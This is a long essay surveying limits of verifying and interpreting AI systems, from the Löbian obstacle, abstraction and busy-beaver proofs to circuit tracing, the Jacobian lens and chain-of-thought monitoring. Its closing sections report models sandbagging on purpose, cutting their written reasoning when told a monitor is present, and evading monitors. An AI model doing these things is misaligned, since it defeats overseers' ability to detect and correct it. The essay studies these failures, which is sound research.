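1. Suppose that T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
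2. L says that S is true if T proves L. Since T proves both L and the condition in L, it proves S.
3. T vouches for its own proofs of S, so S is true.
4. These steps show that if T proves L, then S is true. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and the conclusion is exactly L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can confirm that it has proved L, and by step 4 it follows that S is true. T has therefore proved S.

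The proof works for any statement S. If the agent's system could prove that everything it proves is true, S could be "every possible action is at least as good as the default", and the agent could prove that any action was acceptable. If the agent uses a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, it can't take the step from "provable" to "true". It then can't use this route to approve any new version of itself that uses the same system, even when the change is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

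Too much trust leads to mistakes that are easy to see without formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants somebody to press a button but doesn't mind when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because at the next moment it will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed later. At the next moment it reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC avoids this procrastination paradox because it can't justify waiting and presses the button at once.

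### What the workarounds achieve

The simplest way around the obstacle is to use a sequence of proof systems. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as T₀ and give each higher system axioms stating that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven replacements the agent uses T₀, and the sequence has no lower system for its successor to use.

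A better version allows an endless series of replacements. Each system can trust the next, but only on claims that a computer could check up to any given moment, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, notes that agents of this type must keep changing, because they can trust a slightly different successor but not an exact copy of themselves.

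Another proposal, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself for some of its goals and also avoids the procrastination paradox. But the agent trusts the copy only about later decisions, so if it saw the copy solve the problem it was working on, it could not simply adopt the answer. With most of the designs on the list, an agent also cannot fully rely on its own notes. If it proves a difficult theorem, writes it down and reads it a week later, it knows that it once proved the theorem but cannot conclude that the theorem is true.

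*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes instead that the second agent be allowed to think but not act. For a system that modifies itself, this restriction could mean rewriting only certain parts of its code.

Giving up strict proof might remove the obstacle altogether. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators that weigh arguments to produce a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them, and the paper describes it as plausible that such an estimator could trust itself. Nobody has shown that one can, and an earlier attempt to replace proofs with probabilities ran into a version of the procrastination paradox.

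A human overseer can avoid most of this. Suppose she requires an AI's verifier to accept only proofs in ZFC. She can believe that what ZFC proves about the AI is true, as most mathematicians would, without having to prove this in ZFC. That belief makes her reasoning one step stronger than ZFC, which is enough to approve one system. The obstacle affects her only if that system must approve its own successors without her. It also doesn't depend on the capability gap, because Löb's theorem is about proof systems, and a superintelligence could use the same axioms as a first-year student.

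The more serious difficulty for her is that a proof about an AI's actions has to include assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent of this kind must start from assumed probabilities for what it will observe, so its proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. In their design, however, the verifier compares expected results, which depend on almost everything the agent assumes about the world. If those assumptions are wrong, the suggester can supply a valid proof that a disastrous action is better than doing nothing.

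## When an abstraction can replace a full simulation

Premise 2 is that an overseer's model of a system must be a simulation. The main argument against it is that a much simpler description can sometimes answer the overseer's question exactly, even if no simulation would ever answer it.

Suppose a counter starts at 7 and goes up by 2 every second, and an overseer wants to know whether it will ever show an even number. If she runs a copy, she sees 9, 11, 13 and so on, but however long she watches, the run alone doesn't rule out an even number later. If she instead tracks only whether the number is odd or even, she can answer at once. The counter starts at an odd number, and adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, so it will never show an even one.

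Parity is an exact abstraction of the counter, because simplifying before a step gives the same result as simplifying after it. Starting from 7, the overseer can simplify to "odd" and apply the simplified rule, which leaves parity unchanged, or she can let the counter step to 9 and then simplify. She gets "odd" either way. In symbols, if f is one step of the system, g is one step of the abstraction and s is the simplification, then s(f(x)) = g(s(x)) for every state x.

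Many simplifications fail this test. If the overseer kept only the first digit, 17 and 19 would both become 1. A second later the counter would show 19 in one case and 21 in the other, so somebody who knew only that the first digit was 1 couldn't tell whether it would stay 1 or become 2. The test is much stricter than Conant and Ashby's, whose "model" only has to assign a response to each state.

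### Allowing false alarms

An overseer who can't find an exact abstraction may still be able to prove that a system is safe by using a sound over-approximation, a description that includes everything the system can do and possibly some things it can't. Checking this description may produce false alarms, but it won't miss any violation the system could commit.

Suppose a medical pump starts at a dose of 0 units. Every hour it raises the dose by 2, or resets it to 0 if the dose is above 8. A dose above 15 would harm the patient. An engineer can rule out a harmful dose without simulating every hour by considering the whole range of doses from 0 to 10. The pump starts in this range and stays there, because a dose of 8 or less rises to at most 10 and a dose between 8 and 10 drops to 0. The pump will therefore never give a dose above 15, however long it runs.

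A proof of this kind must show that the set contains the starting state, that no step leads out of it, and that it contains no forbidden state.

Now suppose the pump's valve jams at a dose of exactly 5. The range from 0 to 10 includes 5, so the engineer gets a warning, although the pump gives only even doses. He can remove this false alarm by tracking parity as well as the range.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, automates this method. A tool runs the program on descriptions such as "between 0 and 10" or "even" instead of particular values. When it can't determine a result precisely, it widens the description so it never leaves out anything the program could do. Rice's theorem still applies, so any such tool that always finishes must raise false alarms about some safe programs.

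### Shortcuts through complicated processes

A defender of premise 2 could reply that counters and pumps are too simple to prove much. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation. If advanced AI systems are like this, an overseer might seem to need a full simulation.

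Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact abstractions of all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and simplified each block to a single cell. An abstraction was exact if running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying gave the same result as simplifying first and then running some other rule for one step. They found exact abstractions for 240 of the rules.

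Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. A stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block from each end at every step, so a stretch of 100 is gone after 50 steps of rule 128, or 150 steps of rule 146.

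The pattern of blocks can be predicted perfectly even though individual cells remain as hard to predict as before. Changing one cell at the start can cause differences among the cells that spread without limit, but the pattern of blocks stays exactly the same if the block containing that cell was solid black neither before nor after the change.

Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, in which black cells are cars and white cells are empty road. An exact abstraction that keeps only the number of cars in each pair of cells shows how traffic jams develop, without tracking every car's exact position.

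Rule 110 is a harder test because it is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation from the right starting pattern, and some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact abstraction even here, but it keeps almost no information. It tracks only the pattern white-black-white-black-white, which Rule 110 never produces, so it predicts only that this pattern will be absent after the start.

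In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that this example may seem trivial and offer a better one. Albert and Culik had designed a universal automaton whose cells have 14 possible states, but they left some entries in its rule table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the table by having the cell stay unchanged in those cases. The completed automaton has an exact four-state abstraction in which nothing ever changes. The abstraction records the positions of three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. An overseer could use it to predict where those structures will be in a billion steps, but not what the automaton will have computed by then.

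Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a process can be irreducible in its details and still have easily predictable features. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a gas, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. The paper concludes that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects "our failure to identify the relevant variables". This is too optimistic as a general claim, because no choice of variables would let an observer determine, for every computation that rule 110 can carry out, whether it ever finishes. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found no abstraction for 16 of the 256 rules, though they don't know whether a larger search would have found some.

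### Proving that a machine never stops

Alfonseca and colleagues used very small programs to illustrate how hard containment would be in practice. One version of Tibor Radó's 1962 busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. When they wrote, the record for five states was 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had determined whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. They argued that deciding whether a superintelligence could harm people must be harder than this.

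*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the record can't be beaten. The proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The ones that stop were easy, because a computer can run them for 47 million steps, but running the others could never show that they run forever.

For this, Blanchard and colleagues wrote programs called deciders, almost all of which use over-approximation. A decider searches for a set of configurations of the machine and its tape that includes the starting configuration but no configuration in which the machine stops, and that no step leads out of. If it finds one, the machine never stops, for the same reason that the pump never gives a dose above 15.

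The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the loop. But the proof assistant Coq, which checks every deduction mechanically, can check the proof for all 181 million machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

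This is a clear counterexample to premise 2, since people established what these machines would do without simulating them to the end, which would have been impossible. It also counts against premise 3, because nobody needed to understand most of the machines individually.

The result is consistent with the more general point of Alfonseca and colleagues that no single method can work for every number of states. Even six states may be too many. One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect generates a sequence of numbers starting at 8. If a number x is even, the next one is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next one is (3x − 1)/2. The machine stops only if, at some point, it has generated more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has been able to prove that it won't happen.

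Still, people have often been too pessimistic about particular cases. Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Allen Brady published a solution in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

### What a gatekeeper has to admit

An overseer seldom needs a correct verdict on every possible program. A company might have to let its payroll programs run and keep harmful programs out, but be free to refuse any other program, even a harmless one. Pérez-Acle makes this precise in his admission theorem. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. She needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

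O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The theorem states that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements if and only if some set A of this kind is decidable. If she may keep some programs waiting forever, she needs only a procedure that eventually confirms every member of A and nothing else.

The proof is that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict is herself a procedure for deciding which programs belong to A, and anyone with such a procedure can use it as a gatekeeper. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows how much the difficulty of her task depends on which programs she must admit. If she must admit every safe program, then O and P are the same and the earlier impossibility results apply, but the task can be easy if she only has to admit programs written in some simple, recognisable form.

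The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs, called eBPF programs, is a gatekeeper of this kind. It follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values each variable could have, much as the engineer did with the pump. It rejects the program unless it can rule out any use of memory that the program isn't allowed to access.

Proof-carrying code also fits the theorem, since the gatekeeper admits exactly the programs that arrive with a valid proof.

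Alfonseca and colleagues objected that verification works only for restricted programs. But a verifier such as eBPF's restricts which programs can run, regardless of who wrote them, so it would check a superintelligence's program in the same way as any other. This answers the objection only as long as the superintelligence can't act except through programs that somebody checks.

A simple check may reject many acceptable models. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a small machine with three, four or five states, including more than five million with five states. His safety check admitted a model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it, even in a part that would never run. It never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. His confidentiality check admitted only models that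 could not publish anything, and the share of permitted models it admitted fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent.

These figures reflect the crudeness of the checks, not undecidability, because a better algorithm can classify models this small perfectly. Even a simple check for loops made no mistakes on the requirement that a machine always answer. But if the other shares keep falling as models grow, checks this crude won't help much with large programs.

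### Guarantees about the world

An eBPF program that passes the verifier won't corrupt the kernel's memory, but people who worry about superintelligence want guarantees about what happens to humans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to provide them. It argues that testing alone will not be enough, and compares AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

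The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier can check its outputs alone. An overseer could then control a system she did not understand, and premise 4 would no longer matter for the AI. But she would have to trust the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should ideally be able to understand it. They list options ranging from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics.

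Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They instead suggest another over-approximation, in which the world model allows for a set of things each person might do and the verifier checks every one of them.

Suppose an AI controls the traffic lights at a crossroads. If the world model allows drivers to do anything that a car can do, the verifier may be able to prove that the lights will never be green in both directions, but not that there will be no collisions, because somebody might drive through a red light. To rule out collisions, the engineers would have to assume more about drivers, and the guarantee would fail if a driver broke those assumptions.

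Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by saying that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only about 37 per cent over a million. Such a guarantee requires somebody to know ε, and it is much more useful for a short task than for an AI that runs for years.

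They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. But that is little help to an overseer if the only accurate model is inside the AI and she can't read it. The AI also only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

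Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

The outlook for the verifier seems better than for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that advances in AI would make formal proofs much easier to produce, and there are early signs of this. Blanchard and colleagues report that AI systems proved 58 per cent of the first 100 lemmas, or intermediate results, in the formal proof for the four-state busy beaver. But the mechanisms already in use do less than this would require. In November 2026 Pérez-Acle listed several, such as the eBPF verifier, limits on computation and learned classifiers,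 which judge or restrict programs but don't prove anything about what a program will do to people.

### Finding an abstraction and defending it

Somebody has to find an abstraction before an overseer can use it. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no way to construct one directly, so they proposed candidates and tested them. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ possible patterns, and a candidate assigns each pattern a color, black or white. This gives 65,536 candidates for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. At a thousand candidates a second, testing all those for blocks of seven would take more than 10²⁷ years.

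Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, handled blocks of seven cells on an ordinary laptop. Their program builds each candidate abstraction one pattern at a time and abandons it as soon as it breaks the condition for exactness. They found 56 new abstractions linking pairs of elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but they don't know how to prove that there are no more.

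Checking an abstraction is far easier than finding one. For blocks of seven cells, a laptop can quickly run the 2²¹ (about two million) tests that a candidate must pass. An overseer could therefore benefit from an AI's greater capability by having it search for an abstraction, and she would not have to trust the AI as long as she could check the result. Nobody has yet done this for a large neural network, and the abstractions that researchers extract from trained networks are usually only approximate.

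Approximate abstractions can fail even if nobody is trying to defeat them. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) warns that averaging can remove details that prove crucial, that many methods assume a system close to equilibrium, and that a description at one scale is not enough when feedback between scales is important. Abstractions are even less reliable against an adversary. The gas law works because molecules don't coordinate their movements. If they did, they could all gather in one corner of the room, and the law would fail. An AI system that knew which averages its overseer was watching might be able to keep them normal while doing something harmful.

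Sound over-approximations don't have this weakness, because they cover everything the system can do, including anything hostile. To defeat one, an attacker has to find a false assumption or a mistake in the checker. At the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest, for example, Manfred Paul used a mistake in how the eBPF verifier tracked value ranges to take full control of a Linux computer.

Overseers may use a correct abstraction to check the wrong property. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so this specification would need a very detailed world model. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

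An overseer also cannot expect to find an abstraction that answers whatever question she chooses. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the system determines which simplifications are valid, and that the observer's interests only influence the choice among those. For example, she might want to know whether a computation in rule 110 will finish, but have only an abstraction that rules out one pattern of five cells.

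### Descriptions that fit anything

Researchers who study neural networks often use a version of exact abstraction called causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm as a description of the network, and a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They then alter part of that activity, usually by replacing it with activity from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

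*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that passing this test means nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under fairly mild assumptions any network can then be made to fit any algorithm. The paper demonstrated this using language models with random weights and a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, but with a sufficiently powerful map they matched an algorithm for it in 100 per cent of the tests.

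The counter that starts at 7 shows how this can happen. A table could pair 7 with the opening position of a recorded chess game, 9 with the position after the first move, 11 with the position after the second, and so on. Looking up the counter's number and then playing the next recorded move gives the same position as letting the counter step and then looking up the new number. If no position occurs twice, the chess game is an exact abstraction of the counter for as long as the game lasts. But all the information about the game is in the table, and whoever wrote the table must already have known the game. Parity is different, because anyone can tell whether a number is odd without knowing what the counter will do next.

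Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only simple maps, usually linear ones. A linear map roughly requires each variable of the algorithm to correspond to a weighted sum of the network's internal values. But if no simple map works, researchers can't tell whether the algorithm is the wrong description of the network or the network stores the right information in a more complicated form.

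## How well interpretable summaries describe neural networks

A formal match between a network and an algorithm is weak evidence that people understand the network. A more practical test is whether people who have read a summary of the network can predict its behavior on inputs they haven't seen. Researchers call this simulatability, although it requires only prediction.

Suppose a bank's AI model approves a nurse's loan and gives her steady job as the reason. A reader can infer that the model would also approve a teacher with a steady job, but not whether it would approve a pensioner. If the model then rejects the teacher, its explanation has misled the reader.

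*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) turns this idea into a measurement. A person sees a model's input, its output and its explanation. For each new input, she then either predicts the model's output or says that she can't tell. The explanation has high generality if it lets her make predictions about a wide range of inputs, and high precision if her predictions match what the model does. "I approved this nurse because she is this nurse" is perfectly precise but has no generality, because it applies only to her. "I approve everyone" is general but imprecise, because it covers every applicant and is wrong about many of them.

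Chen and colleagues found that explanations by GPT-4 and similar models had low precision, and that the more plausible explanations were no more precise than the others. An overseer therefore can't tell which explanations are reliable by how plausible they sound.

Even high precision may mean little. If a bank approves nine applicants in ten, someone who always guesses "approved" is right 90 per cent of the time without reading anything. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares how well people predict a model before and after they see its explanations. It also runs the same test with language models instead of people.

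A summary can also have a high average score yet omit the behavior an overseer most wants to know about. Suppose a coding assistant adds a hidden security flaw to one program in 10,000. The summary "it writes the program that the user asked for" is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but the overseer cares only about the remaining case. She needs to know what the summary leaves out and whether that could include harmful behavior.

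### Explaining one neuron at a time

A model's explanation of itself might have little to do with how it reached its answer, so many researchers look inside the network instead. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a small unit that produces a number, called its activation, for each fragment of text the network reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the search for what makes each neuron active.

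*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a three-step method for explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. First, GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron, such as "mentions of Canada", based on passages on which the neuron was active. Second, GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be at each point in a passage. Researchers call this step simulation, although GPT-4 only predicts the activations. Third, the researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The score is based on the correlation between the two, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation was useless.

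OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and the method worked less well on larger models.

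Neurons are hard to summarize partly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since moved on to features, patterns of activity across many neurons that more often correspond to a single concept. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* estimates that a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 could easily have hundreds of millions of features to explain, if not billions.

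These explanations leave out what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might cause the next word to start with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and the explanation "full stops" fits both. Accurate explanations of every neuron would be something like a list of a machine's parts that includes what triggers each part but not how the parts fit together.

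The scores also depend on the text that researchers use. If the Canada neuron is also active when the network reads a certain password, and none of the test passages contains that password, the explanation can still get a perfect score. OpenAI warns that even explanations with high scores could do very badly on unusual text, because they only describe a correlation.

### Replacing part of the network with something readable

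*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that shows how a network's parts fit together. Researchers build a substitute for the network out of features that people can interpret, then study the substitute.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, has two main types of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name to a later pronoun. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position and contain the neurons that respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues leave the attention layers unchanged and train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Training penalises the transcoder for errors and for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small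 commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average at each position.

The researchers can then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and run the result, which they call a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next fragment of text matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test left out cases where the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on about half of the harder fragments will soon produce a different text, so it is a poor simulation.

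To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model. They copy the original's attention patterns for that prompt and, wherever a transcoder's output differs from the original's, add an error term equal to the difference. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it for any features. To judge the features, we need to know how much the error terms contribute to the output.

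The researchers use the corrected version to draw an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature (or an error term) and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and a person then groups related nodes by hand.

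In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their attribution graph, a group of features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, which combined with a group for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the model itself relied on the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

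This is a demanding kind of simulatability, because the summary correctly predicted how the network would behave after an alteration nobody had tried. In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" were active before it started the line ending in that word, which nobody could have learned from reading the poem.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. The examples they published come from that quarter, and they write that even in those examples, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

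### What the graphs miss

The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph the method produced, the model answered B because a feature that marks correct answers was active on that option. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which was the interesting part.

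The error terms are a more worrying gap. In one test, a user asked the model to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, which the scrambled request did not resemble. Attackers can deliberately choose strange inputs, so the method is likely to be weakest against attacks, when an overseer most needs it.

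The graphs also show only active features, although a model may do something because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why it invented a fact about somebody, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A model might also give dangerous advice because a feature that normally triggers a refusal did not activate, and that feature would not be in the graph. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

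Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model adds two numbers below 100, a task for which they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums. They found that several labels they had based only on example texts were wrong. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They wonder how much worse their mistakes must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features", for which there is no table of correct answers.

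The replacement may reach the same result as the original through different steps. When the researchers altered a feature in both the original and the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean changes in exactly the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer.

An attribution graph is therefore nearly the opposite of a sound over-approximation, such as the range of doses for the medical pump. A graph includes only some of what the network did on one prompt, so finding nothing sinister in it proves very little. Finding something sinister is better evidence, because researchers can then test the finding on the original network, as they did with Texas. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made such tests possible for outsiders too, at least on models with public weights.

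### Reading words from a model's internal state

A more recent method, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks only for concepts that the model is ready to express in its output, rather than tracing the whole computation. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how each output of a function changes with each input.

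At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculate how a small change in that list would affect the chance of the model producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from effects that occur in only one context. With the averages, they can turn the internal state at any point into a ranked list of words.

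In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It output only the sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still.

The researchers checked that these words were connected to the model's behaviour. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the Soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the internal representations of many concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they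 swapped the rest.

The lens can show an overseer what a model doesn't write. It showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic had trained to produce malicious code. During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model sometimes displayed malicious tendencies that had otherwise been hidden. This could help when models recognise a sandbox, because an overseer could remove the recognition instead of making the sandbox more realistic.

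The lens leaves out most of what is in the network. The readable part of the internal state, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity. The lens produces noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't be certain whether those layers contain nothing readable or the lens fails to read it. Its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary.

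Anthropic's researchers suppressed the J-space to find out what the model could do without it. The model's accuracy on questions like the one about Dallas fell to nearly zero under the strongest suppression. But the model could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

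The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. The researchers showed it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked instead what part of speech would come next.

So a harmful plan with several silent steps would probably show up in the lens, but a harmful habit might not. A coding assistant could learn to skip a security check in certain files as automatically as Claude picks an adjective, and the overseer would then see nothing unusual in the lens.

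Other researchers train a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. The answers are not limited to single words, and an overseer can ask whatever she likes, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. But the reader will produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support one, and may base it only on what models usually do in similar situations. The overseer can check for this by altering the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did with soccer and rugby, and seeing whether the answer changes to match. This check can show only that the reader detects concepts she knows how to insert, and a capable model may have others that people have no words for.

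### Reasoning that a model writes down

The easiest summary to obtain is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that most leading models now write out in ordinary language before they answer. OpenAI and other companies use automatic monitors to check this text for signs of bad intentions. Monitorability is the degree to which such a monitor can detect misbehaviour.

A chain of thought is a more useful summary than an explanation a model gives afterwards, because the model often needs the chain of thought to solve the problem. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a record of her working because she can't hold all the steps in her head. Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that language models also rely on written steps. Suppressing the J-space harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its steps, presumably because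 it no longer had to keep them in its internal state.

The record is informative only while the model needs it and doesn't tailor it to the reader. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor on both counts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as a time horizon, based on mathematics competition problems that a model solves half the time under this condition. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When the institute asked both models to obey a constraint on how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of cases and Sol in 48 per cent, but compliance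 fell over longer stretches of reasoning.

In one experiment, OpenAI tested monitors by telling Astra to break into a planted target, because the model rarely did so unprompted. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was in use. The message didn't ask Astra to hide anything, but the model wrote far less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught all of them.

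Watching a model's actions doesn't help if it misbehaves by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI told two models, Sol and Astra, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, the chain-of-thought monitor flagged nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which looks at the whole record, caught almost none from either model. Unlike a break-in, which leaves evidence, a deliberate error looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model underperforming covertly.

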